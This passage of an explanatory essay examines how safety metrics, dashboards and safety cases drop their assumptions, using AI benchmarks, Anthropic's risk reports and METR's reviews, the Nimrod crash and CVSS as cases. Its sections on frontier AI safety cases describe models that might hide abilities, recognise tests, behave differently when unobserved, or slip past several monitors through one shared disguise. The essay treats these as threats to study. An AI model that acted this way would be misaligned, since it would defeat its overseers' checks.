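The third row matters most for packaging. About two-thirds of the benchmarks have no documentation of their main gaps, so even a dashboard that reproduced all of the documentation would leave those gaps out. The counts depend on the reviewers' judgement about what qualifies as a known risk or a principled scale, and they give equal weight to popular and obscure benchmarks. Even so, they are far too lopsided for a few disputed classifications to change the overall pattern.

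Yu and colleagues also show why a pass rate is not a risk. They multiply the share of harmful requests that a model doesn't refuse by how often people make such requests in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. For Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, their inputs give:

| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Unrefused requests per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
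| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | about 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | about 9,000 |

The refusal rates are all above 80%, but the last column varies by a factor of about 800. Two of the paper's printed results, the equivalent of 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content, don't follow from its formula, so a reader who copied only the final column would put those two in the wrong order. The calculation also assumes that real requests are as easy to refuse as the benchmark's prompts, and it ignores severity, although one unrefused request about self-harm may matter more than a thousand about sex.

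### What a dashboard adds

A dashboard can introduce problems that no single benchmark has. Suppose a team runs four safety tests of 1,000 prompts each on two models and shows the share of acceptable answers.

| Test | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 99.5% | 97.0% |
| Privacy | 99.0% | 97.5% |
| Self-harm | 99.3% | 97.5% |
| Weapons | 92.2% | 98.0% |
| Average | 97.5% | 97.5% |

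The two averages are identical, but Model C gives unacceptable answers about weapons almost four times as often as Model D. A plain average assumes that a failure on any test is equally bad and that a good result on one can make up for a bad result on another. Few people would accept these assumptions if they saw them in writing, but people can calculate an average without stating them.

Ranking magnifies small differences. If two models have true rates of 97.6% and 97.4% on a 1,000-prompt test, the worse one will score higher in about four tests out of ten. With ten models that are all equally safe at 97.5%, chance alone would put an average of 1.5 percentage points between first and last place. The ranking shows a winner and a loser in both cases. Error bars would show the overlap, but designers often leave them out because ten overlapping bars make an untidy chart.

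Colour-coding the scores removes more information. If the dashboard turns green at 97.5%, a model scoring 97.4% is amber, while one scoring 97.6% is the same green as one scoring 99.9%. The mortgage market made a similar mistake when it treated a credit score of 620 as a category boundary.

### Epoch's capability index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one number and handles averaging much better than a plain dashboard. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that a bad model and an extremely bad model both score 0% on a hard test, so no single benchmark can track progress for long. Their method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumes that the model's score is 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))). This puts models that take overlapping sets of tests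 on one scale, even if the oldest and newest have no test in common.

On this scale, a rise from 90% to 95% on a benchmark counts as much as a rise from 50% to 68%, because each increases the log-odds of success by about 0.75. This is usually more sensible than adding up percentage points, which would make the second rise more than three times as large.

Epoch's index assumes that one number can describe a model. A model that is excellent at programming and poor at reading diagrams can receive the same score as one with the opposite strengths. The benchmarks researchers have chosen to build also determine what counts as capability, and many test mathematics and programming. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so only differences between scores carry information. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR expresses ability in terms of how long tasks take humans, which is easier to interpret, while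 Epoch gives up that advantage to combine many benchmarks.

Epoch has tested its own index against ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's staff. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This result doesn't contradict the index, which ranks models against one another but doesn't measure whether the top model is good enough for a given job. A buyer who treats the top score as proof that a model can do a job has added that assumption.

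The missing unit matters when a decision depends on the pace of progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for the pace of progress. The company reaches this threshold when overall capabilities improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research, and the acceleration is plausibly due to AI. But "twice as fast" depends on the scale. If a model's time horizon goes from one hour to two, four and eight in equal periods, progress is accelerating when measured in hours and steady when measured in doublings. Anyone who uses an index to judge whether the threshold has been reached has to defend the choice of scale as well as the data.

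### AILuminate's safety grades

AILuminate is a safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium that also includes academics. It sends a chatbot thousands of hidden prompts covering 12 categories of hazard, from violent crime to bad medical advice, and uses AI evaluators to decide which responses violate its standard. MLCommons then gives the chatbot one of five grades, mostly by comparing its violation rate with that of a reference system built from small, openly available models.

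| Grade | Share of responses that violate the standard |
|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference |
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of responses |

Four of the grades are relative to a reference system, which a buyer who sees only "Good" is unlikely to guess. If the reference system violates the standard on 2% of prompts, chatbots at 1.1% and 2.9% are both Good, while one at 0.9% is Very Good. If MLCommons later adopts a safer reference at 1%, the chatbot at 0.9% drops to Good although its behaviour hasn't changed. If MLCommons keeps the old reference, the grades stay comparable over time, but "Good" may eventually describe a chatbot that is worse than most of its competitors.

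The top grade is an absolute standard and very hard to measure. It requires fewer than 12 violations on 12,000 prompts. A judge model with the 97% specificity from an earlier example would wrongly flag about 360 acceptable answers, so no chatbot could earn the grade if that judge alone scored the answers.

The paper that introduced MLCommons's *AILuminate* benchmark (Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) lists uncertainty in the evaluators and the restriction to single prompts among its limitations. A company whose customers will hold long conversations with a chatbot sees the same grade as one that answers single questions through a search box, though the restriction matters for the first and hardly at all for the second.

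### The case for simple public scores

Simple scores have advantages, and METR's chart has most of them. Before it appeared, a politician who asked how fast AI was improving would have received a list of benchmark percentages that meant little to anyone outside the field. The chart uses human working time, a unit everyone understands. Nguyen and Fithian credit it with helping to start a campaign to slow AI development, and cite a comparison with the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide that helped focus attention on the climate. Kwa's caveats without the chart would not have had that effect.

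Publication also lets other people find errors. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to its analysis code and data, so two statisticians outside the project could rebuild the chart and improve it. Outsiders can't check a company's private dashboard this way. Independent scores also let buyers compare a developer's claims with outside results. Hidden prompts like AILuminate's make it harder for a developer to train for the test.

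This resembles Philippe Jorion's defence of value-at-risk as a rough signal, and it has the same limits. METR's chart is good evidence that AI models have been improving exponentially at software tasks, because that conclusion holds even if every point has a large error, but it is poor evidence that one model is 20% better than another, a comparison that Kwa says makes little sense. The chart of 50% horizons also doesn't show the slope, which matters for a decision about a particular job. Depending on the slope, a model with a 12-hour horizon could succeed on 82% or 92% of one-hour tasks.

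## Assumptions in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. British nuclear plants have needed one for decades, and offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people. Some AI developers now publish similar documents, with test scores and monitoring results as part of the evidence. Readers of a dashboard have to decide for themselves what a score proves, but a safety case has to include that explanation, so the assumptions behind the score ought to be harder to lose.

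### The parts of the argument

The test of 300 prompts could form a very small safety case:

| Part | What it is | In the 300-prompt example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the authors want readers to accept | At most about 1% of live answers are harmful |
| Context | The use and setting that the claim covers | Single questions in English, put to the March version |
| Evidence | Results that support the claim | No harmful outputs on 300 prompts |
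| Argument | Why the evidence supports the claim | The rule of three |
| Assumptions | Conditions the authors accept without proving them | The prompts resemble live ones, and the reviewer spots every harmful answer |
| Defeaters | Reasons the argument might fail | Some users will try to get around the safeguards |

In a full safety case, the writers split the main claim into smaller ones until evidence directly supports each one. Engineers often draw the result as a diagram in goal structuring notation, which has its own symbol for an assumption. A defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, the claim or the step between them. If the writers can answer it, for instance by testing attempts to get around the safeguards, the case becomes stronger. If they can't, they should narrow the claim.

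People still lose assumptions in this format. An assumption is a claim the authors accepted without arguing for it, but a reader who sees it in a tidy diagram may take it as settled. A large case can contain hundreds of claims, and the person who signs it may read only the one at the top. The diagram also omits any assumptions its authors didn't notice.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and that they would find more problems if they had to show how it could be unsafe. A British inquiry had recently described a safety case that closely fits this criticism.

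### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, XV230, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister the government asked to investigate, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably leaked onto a duct carrying very hot air from the engines. Part of the ductwork was added in about 1979 and permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment ten years later, and together they created a serious fire risk.

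The Nimrod's safety case should have identified the risk. BAE Systems compiled the safety case with a project team at the Ministry of Defence, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the review's finding that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". An open hazard is one that nobody has yet shown to be under control, and an unclassified one has no risk grade. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems gave its customer the impression that the work was complete and deliberately withheld the number of hazards still open. The project team and QinetiQ also failed to read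 the company's reports properly before accepting them. The project team later graded the outstanding hazards itself and rated the fire risk from the hot duct "Tolerable".

The open hazards are an extreme case of information not being passed on, since one party concealed it and the others didn't look. The whole exercise was also shaped by a belief that nobody had to communicate. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

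A long record without a fire is evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a fleet flies 10,000 hours a year for 30 years without a fire of this kind. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 300,000 hours, or one fire every ten years. Even that limit holds only if the aircraft stayed the same throughout, but the Nimrods had aged and acquired new equipment.

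The belief also changed how people compiled the case. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains that the review called the work "archaeological" because staff dug up old design documents to show that the aircraft was safe instead of analysing it afresh. In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) described the result as "paper safety". The faults he listed included excessive length, obscure language, routine outsourcing, a lack of input from the people who flew and maintained the aircraft, and prior assumptions of safety. His review had recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", which would at least point authors towards the question Leveson wanted them to ask.

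Haddon-Cave's review, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, concluded that a competent safety case would have found the fire risks and prevented the accident. The review had the advantage of knowing which hazard mattered, but its conclusion is still persuasive because a hot-air duct had burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, while the safety case was unfinished. Defenders of safety cases can fairly reply that the Nimrod shows only what happens when people do the work badly. But the officials who accepted this case could not tell it was bad without reading it closely, and they had little reason to because it looked finished.

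### Putting a number on confidence

A figure for how much confidence a whole safety case deserves is appealing when officials can't read every claim in it. In 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 proposed techniques for calculating one. Most used a form of probability theory to combine experts' judgements of how strong each piece of evidence was. The inventors usually supported their techniques with a worked example that produced a sensible answer.

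Graydon and Holloway altered examples from the techniques' inventors and found that every technique could produce an implausible result. In one kind of counterexample, a serious gap in one part of an argument barely lowered the overall figure because strong evidence elsewhere made up for it.

In a safety case, as on a dashboard, a simple average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a case covers ten hazards, any of which could destroy an aircraft. The experts are 99% confident that nine of them are under control, but only 10% confident about the tenth. The average is about 90%, as it would be for a second case with 90% confidence in every hazard. If the judgements are independent, the chance that all ten hazards are under control is 9% in the first case and 35% in the second. More importantly, an engineer who saw the separate judgements in the first case would know which hazard to fix, but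 the average conceals it.

Graydon and Holloway showed that the techniques can go wrong, but not how often they would in practice. They concluded only that the techniques need much more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system. A confidence figure is itself a packaged metric, so it can be reported without its own assumptions and can also hide those of the safety case it describes.

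### Two safeguards with a shared weakness

The assumption that two things fail independently is especially easy to miss because it often appears only as a multiplication. Suppose a developer has two safeguards against harmful actions by an AI agent, and each misses 10% of those actions. Multiplying the two rates gives 1% as the share that both miss, which is correct only if the misses are independent.

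If half of each safeguard's misses have a single cause, such as a disguise that fools both, that cause alone lets 5% of harmful actions past both safeguards. If the other misses, also 5% for each, are independent, they coincide for 0.25% of harmful actions. Both safeguards then miss about 5.25% (0.05 + 0.05²), more than five times the figure in the safety case. Nuclear engineers call the shared fraction of failures the beta factor.

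| Number of safeguards | All misses independent | A tenth share one cause | Half share one cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 5.25% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.01% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 5.00% |

If the safeguards miss failures independently, each extra one cuts the risk by a factor of ten. But if many of the misses have the same cause, the third and fourth safeguards add almost nothing, even though a diagram with four layers of protection looks much more reassuring than one with two. In that case, the developer would do better to replace one safeguard with something that works differently.

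Testing each safeguard separately can't show whether their misses are independent, because each will miss 10% of harmful actions either way. The developer has to run both safeguards on the same harmful actions and count how many get past both. Out of 200 actions, that should be about two if the misses are independent and about ten if half of each safeguard's misses share a cause. The test also has to include the disguise that fools both, so the developer needs some idea of what the shared cause might be.

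### Arguments proposed for frontier AI

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sorts the safety arguments a developer could make about such a model into four types. Each type needs different assumptions, and the last column gives one that could easily fail.

| Type | What the developer argues | An assumption it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model can't cause a catastrophe | Testers have drawn out everything the model can do |
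| Control | Safeguards would stop the model if it tried | The testers' attacks were as good as the model's would be |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause a catastrophe but won't try | It behaves the same way when nobody is testing it |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge the model to be safe | The advisers are competent and honest |

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on inability at first and to need the other types as models grew more powerful. The order matters to anyone who reads a conclusion without the argument, because the type of argument determines when the conclusion stops holding. A conclusion based on inability no longer holds when the model becomes more capable, and one based on safeguards no longer holds when the model learns to get past them or someone switches them off.

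In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Marie Buhl and colleagues explained how a developer could use a safety case to decide whether to release a model, and how a government could require one. They acknowledged that much had to happen before safety cases could carry great weight in these decisions. Aircraft engineers have decades of data on metal fatigue, but nobody has comparable data on how an AI model might come to deceive its developers.

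### Risk reports in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's risk reports are among the fullest public attempts so far. The first, a trial run, was *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). It judged the risk that the company's models would act on harmful aims of their own, and so contribute to a later catastrophe, to be "very low, but not fully negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that the report covered two models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and extended its conclusion to future models within a specified scope. Specifying the scope was a useful precaution against the conclusion becoming outdated, since a reader could check whether a later model fell within it.

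In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this claim.

Anthropic published its next report, which runs to 186 pages, in August 2026. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) highlights what changed. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". It kept the rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. It also disclosed that it had failed to notice a gap in its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous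 requests, for eleven months, and it revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons.

The gap in the classifiers was a fault nobody had noticed rather than a dropped assumption, so a clearer report would not have revealed it. The claim "the filters are working" in a safety case needs evidence from somebody who keeps checking the filters.

### What one argument assumes

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the misalignment argument is the most formal part of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). The report builds the argument from eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The third is that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour in general and that Anthropic does not know about. Others are that safeguards would probably limit the harm if a model were misaligned,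 that Anthropic has considered the right threats, and that nobody is likely to have deliberately built in misalignment.

The third claim has four supports: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately designed training to go wrong, an examination of how Anthropic trained these particular models, and an alignment assessment, which tests how they behave. For good results in those tests to support a rating of "low", at least six assumptions have to hold:

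| Assumption | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| The model isn't hiding strong abilities | It conceals what it can do, including how well it can conceal things |
| It behaves in tests as it does in use | It recognises the tests |
| The tests include the situations in which it would misbehave | It misbehaves only in rare circumstances |
| The results stay true as models grow | Abilities or tendencies change suddenly with scale |
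| The graders notice misbehaviour | A harmful action looks like ordinary work |
| The model hasn't simply learned to pass these tests | Training rewarded it on similar ones |

Anthropic acknowledges the first four in the full report's list of limitations. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises the last one about AI companies in general, saying that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or only taught them to do well on alignment benchmarks.

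The claims may also fail for the same reason. A model with strong covert abilities might behave well throughout the alignment assessment and also evade the monitoring meant to limit the damage. Multiplying a small chance of misalignment by a small chance of evading the safeguards would then give too low a figure, as in the example of two safeguards. Experience with earlier models could fail in the same way if those models were judged safe because of similar tests.

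### METR's review in October 2026

In October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic had correctly judged the overall level of risk to be low as of July. But their main reason was that the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

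They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples in the internal version that Anthropic had left out of the public one made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report would therefore have overestimated that safeguard.

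METR and Anthropic agreed on the rating "low" but relied on different assumptions. In Clymer's terms, METR made an inability argument, which gets weaker as models become more capable. Anthropic's argument also relied heavily on trustworthiness and control. A board member who hears only that an outside reviewer agreed with the rating might expect it to hold for the next model, but METR's reasoning doesn't support that expectation.

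Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or stop its publication. It made no redactions, and its feedback led to minor changes that didn't alter any conclusions.

METR had much more access for a second assessment, which dealt with AI's effect on the pace of AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had changed its threshold for automated research since the previous report. The two findings are compatible but call for different responses, and a reader who sees only the first could conclude that no action is needed.

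Readers can't fully check this assessment either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a real concern, especially for anyone worried about the pace of progress, but it leaves readers relying on METR's judgement in place of the redacted evidence. This resembles what March and Simon called uncertainty absorption. METR reduced the loss by publishing a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

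Cotra thinks the debate about verifying safety cases has got ahead of the science. On this view, companies' claims about losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise to prove or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Cotra wants outside investigators to concentrate on producing and publishing evidence, so that other scientists can form their own opinions. Cotra is probably right that checking a vague claim achieves little, but a structured argument can help investigators decide what evidence to look for. METR could explain precisely why its reasons differed from Anthropic's because Anthropic had set out its reasons claim by claim.

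### Tying a case to live measurements

A safety case describes a system as it was when the case was written. Engineers have therefore proposed dynamic assurance, which links the claims in a safety case to measurements from the system in use. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) designed a method for detecting what researchers call practical drift, in which operators relax a safeguard slightly to get better performance, no accident follows, and they relax it again. The system appears safe but is running at a higher risk than anyone approved.

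Their example is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway, using a neural network to judge its position from camera images. The danger is that it runs off the side. One barrier switches the network off when its position estimates can't be trusted, for instance because something has hidden the runway markings. The numbers are invented, but they show each step:

1. Before the aircraft enters service, the barrier works in 24 of 32 tests, or 75%. Combined with figures for the other barriers and causes, this gives a 1.6 in 100,000 chance of running off the runway in these conditions.
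2. To get aircraft off the runway faster, the operators let the network stay in control for longer. The barrier then fails, by the original standard, in 4 of the next 10 operations.
3. The method adds the new results to the old ones. The barrier has now worked in 30 of 42 cases, or 71%. The estimated chance of hidden markings also rises, from 5% to 6.7%.
4. The chance of running off the runway goes up to 2.4 in 100,000, which is 1.49 times the approved level.

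The official risk level stays "Low" because the new figure falls in the same box as the old one on a grid of five probability categories and five severity categories. Denney and Pai therefore also track the ratio of the current risk to the approved risk. In the next step of the example, the operators also delay emergency braking, and the risk rises to about 15 times the approved level. This violates the safety target, even though there may have been no accidents. The method can detect the violation because it measures barrier failures, which are far more common than aircraft leaving the runway.

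Adding the new results to the old ones also assumes that the barrier has a fixed success rate, but the operators changed the barrier after the tests. It worked in only six of the ten operations since the change, yet including the older tests raises the estimate to 71%. The more testing a team did before release, the longer its estimate will take to reflect a real decline. A team could instead restart the count after every change, but it would then have very few results to use.

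Chance can also distort the display. The indicator for this barrier stays green if the barrier fails no more than twice in ten operations. A barrier that still works 75% of the time would turn the indicator red in almost half of all batches of ten, while one whose success rate had fallen to 60% would leave it green about one time in six.

In theory, the method describes each success rate by a distribution, which shows how probable each possible value is. After 30 successes in 42 cases, the barrier's true rate could plausibly be between about 57% and 84%. The prototype software passed only the average, 71%, to the next stage of the calculation. Like the green square, that figure doesn't show the sample size.

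Using averages can also make the calculated risk too low when the same uncertainty affects more than one barrier. Suppose two similar barriers either each miss 2% of failures or each miss 18%, and a team thinks both possibilities are equally likely. The average is 10%, and multiplying the averages gives a 1% chance that both barriers miss. But even if the barriers fail independently at whichever rate is true, the chance is either 0.04% or 3.24%, which averages 1.64%. Denney and Pai planned to carry the full distributions through the calculation in a later version. The team would still have to specify that the barriers share the same uncertainty, because two separate distributions don't contain that information.

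## Keeping assumptions attached to a number

People have tried four main ways to stop a number from losing its assumptions: changing how the number is written, publishing documents beside it, legally requiring its makers to disclose more, and building checks into the software that returns it. Some of these work much better against one kind of loss than another.

| Remedy | Assumption not passed on | Assumption set aside | Assumption expired |
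|---|---|---|---|
| Labels in the number itself | Helps while people copy the whole label | Little effect | Helps if the label has a date that someone checks |
| Documents | Help people who open them | Give outsiders evidence to object with | Help only if someone updates them |
| Legal duties | Make the makers write assumptions down | Help if a reviewer can block the use | Help if they require regular review |
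| Software checks | Hard to miss | Make the user override a refusal | Can stop the function on a set date |

### Writing the number differently

In *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy* (1990), Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed that scientists report a figure in five parts, abbreviated as NUSAP. The numeral is the figure itself, and the unit is what it measures. The spread is its range of statistical error. The assessment is a judgement of how reliable the figure is and which way it is likely to be wrong. The pedigree is a set of scores, usually from 0 to 4, for how people produced the figure.

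Take the earlier estimate that 1.1% of a chatbot's outputs broke a rule, which relied on a judge model that the team had checked on only 200 acceptable outputs. In NUSAP form, the result might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Numeral | 1.1 |
| Unit | % of outputs that break the rule (March version, single questions in English) |
| Spread | 0 to 3.4 |
| Assessment | Probably too low for live use, because no test prompt tried to get around the safeguards |
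| Pedigree | Proxy 2, data 2, method 3, validation 0 |

The validation score is 0 because nobody has compared the estimate with live traffic. If the company requires a rate below 2% to release the chatbot, the numeral meets the limit but the top of the spread doesn't. If the limit is 5%, the whole spread meets it, and the decision depends on the assessment and the pedigree, which most reports leave out.

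The pedigree scores have to stay separate because averaging them hides the fact that no one tried to validate this estimate. Their average is 1.75, the same as for an estimate with scores of 2, 2, 2 and 1 whose makers had tried to validate it.

Analysts can also use NUSAP to find material assumptions. Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues (2005) applied it to a model of the world's energy use and plotted how well founded each input was against how much it affected the result. Inputs with a weak pedigree and a large effect deserve attention first. The Dutch environmental assessment agency drew on this work for its guidance on uncertainty. However, there is little evidence on whether people who receive pedigree scores make better decisions.

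The most widespread use of pedigree scores turns them back into a single number. Ecoinvent, a database of the environmental effects of industrial processes, scores its data on qualities such as age and geographical fit, then converts the scores into a measure of spread. The original conversion factors came from expert judgement, so users who see only the spread are relying on another assumption they can't see.

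Software security has a simpler labelling system, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The rating most people see, the base score, measures severity, meaning how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how much damage would follow. It doesn't account for whether anyone is attacking the flaw or what the affected computer does, but many organisations treated it as a measure of risk. Under payment card rules, for example, a company fails its external security scan if the scan finds a flaw with a base score of 4.0 or more. Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci (2014) compared the scores with records of real attacks and found that fixing flaws simply because they scored high was no better than choosing at random.

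FIRST, the association of security teams that maintains CVSS, released version 4.0 in November 2023. Under this version, anyone who publishes a score is supposed to label it by the information behind it. CVSS-B means the base score alone, CVSS-BT adds current threats, CVSS-BE adds the user's own environment, and CVSS-BTE includes all three. Suppose two computers have the same flaw, but one handles payments over the internet and the other sits in a laboratory with no network connection. Their CVSS-B scores are the same, but the laboratory computer's CVSS-BE score can be much lower.

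Users have adopted the labels only in part. The US government's vulnerability database shows "CVSS-B" beside version 4.0 scores, but scores for older flaws mostly come from versions without the labels. The software's maker can't know each customer's environment, so customers have to do extra work to get a BTE score. People can easily stop noticing a label that is nearly always "B". If customers don't enter anything about threats, the formula assumes that attackers are already using the flaw, which is cautious but makes the scores less useful for deciding what to fix first.

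### Documents beside the number

A document can state conditions that won't fit in a label. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that state what an AI model is for, which uses are out of scope and how well it works for different groups. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024) examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. About 74% had a section on training, but only 17% had one on limitations and 15% one on evaluation. Model makers most often left out the information an outside user would need to judge whether a score still held. When the researchers added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, downloads rose moderately, so better documentation may benefit the makers too.

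Medicine has used reporting checklists for longer. TRIPOD, published in 2015, lists what researchers should report about a clinical prediction model, and its 2024 successor, TRIPOD+AI, has 27 items that also cover machine learning. Constanza Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2022) checked 152 studies of machine-learning models from 2018 and 2019 against the original list. The median study reported about 39% of the items. Journals had endorsed the checklist, but an unenforced checklist evidently doesn't produce complete reports, and even a complete report can describe a poor model.

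*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by Tegan McCaslin and colleagues, proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether an AI model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its 28 criteria include reporting the number of questions, the grading method, the uncertainty of the score and the results that would disprove the developer's conclusion.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the criteria to three reports from spring 2025. Two analysts usually judged each test separately, the group settled disagreements, and the companies could object. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19.

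These figures are a baseline, because the companies wrote the reports before the standard existed. They are probably better than the industry average at the time, since the researchers chose unusually detailed reports. Sixteen of the 23 criteria in the overall comparison were partly met by at least one report, so each company could have improved its report by copying the others. None of the three reports met the other seven criteria. No report gave an example question, fully described how testers had tried to draw out the model's best performance, or specified what would falsify its conclusions.

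One of the omissions hid a real change in ability. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, using a version in which the model picks one correct answer. On a harder version, which requires every correct answer, the test's makers found that o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The tie probably reflected the limits of the easier version. OpenAI named the format it used, but it could not have warned readers that it was departing from the makers' recommendation, because they recommended the harder version only after the report came out.

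The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. They caution that the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test.

Better reports mostly help when a metric's makers did not pass on its assumptions. Readers can still miss caveats that are published. METR published a long list of them about its time-horizon chart, but most readers saw only the chart.

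### What American regulators require

The US health rule HTI-1 went further than a voluntary checklist by requiring developers of certified medical-records software to disclose 31 "source attributes" for any predictive tool they supplied, such as a sepsis alert. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists the tool's developer, funding, intended use, out-of-scope uses and training data among these attributes. Developers had to make this information available to users in plain language, though a link to it was enough. They also had to manage the tools' risks. The disclosure requirement took effect in January 2025.

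The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which wrote that rule, has decided to remove both duties. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* summarises its proposal, which would have dropped 34 of the 60 criteria that certified software must meet and removed the "model card" duty from another. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the office cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. In a letter to the office about the proposal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the source attributes to a nutrition label.

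The final rule, HTI-5, drops only 14 criteria but removes the model card requirement. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives the rule's publication date as 28 October 2026 and its effective date as 28 December. The requirement is therefore still in force in early December, but only for a few more weeks. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports the government's estimate of savings from the whole rule, not just from removing the model cards.

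Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a post on a medical blog, gives the office's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, compliance discouraged investment, and other regulators were responsible for the safety of algorithms. Most commenters on the proposal wanted to keep the cards, and some pointed out that the main readers were hospital purchasing and safety teams.

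That reply seems right. A description of training data is of little use to a nurse on a night shift, but it can help a committee decide whether to buy a sepsis alert. One committee member who asks how the vendor determined when sepsis began could protect thousands of patients whose nurses never open the card. Bedside clicks are therefore a poor measure of the rule's value. But nobody seems to have shown that the cards led committees to buy better tools, and two years was a short time to find out.

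Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital system will probably get it, but a small one has less bargaining power and may not know what to ask for.

Bank supervisors instead required banks to have someone challenge their models. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on "model risk", warning banks about decisions based on models that were wrong or misused. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted the guidance in 2017. Its *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who know enough to find a model's limits, have no stake in its approval and have enough authority to force a change.

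If people set an assumption aside, such reviewers can refuse to approve the model. The supervisors also understood that a model's users make poor critics, since they are less likely to question a result that benefits them and may think a model is safe because its results look good. The guidance recommended using ranges rather than single figures and reviewing every model at least once a year.

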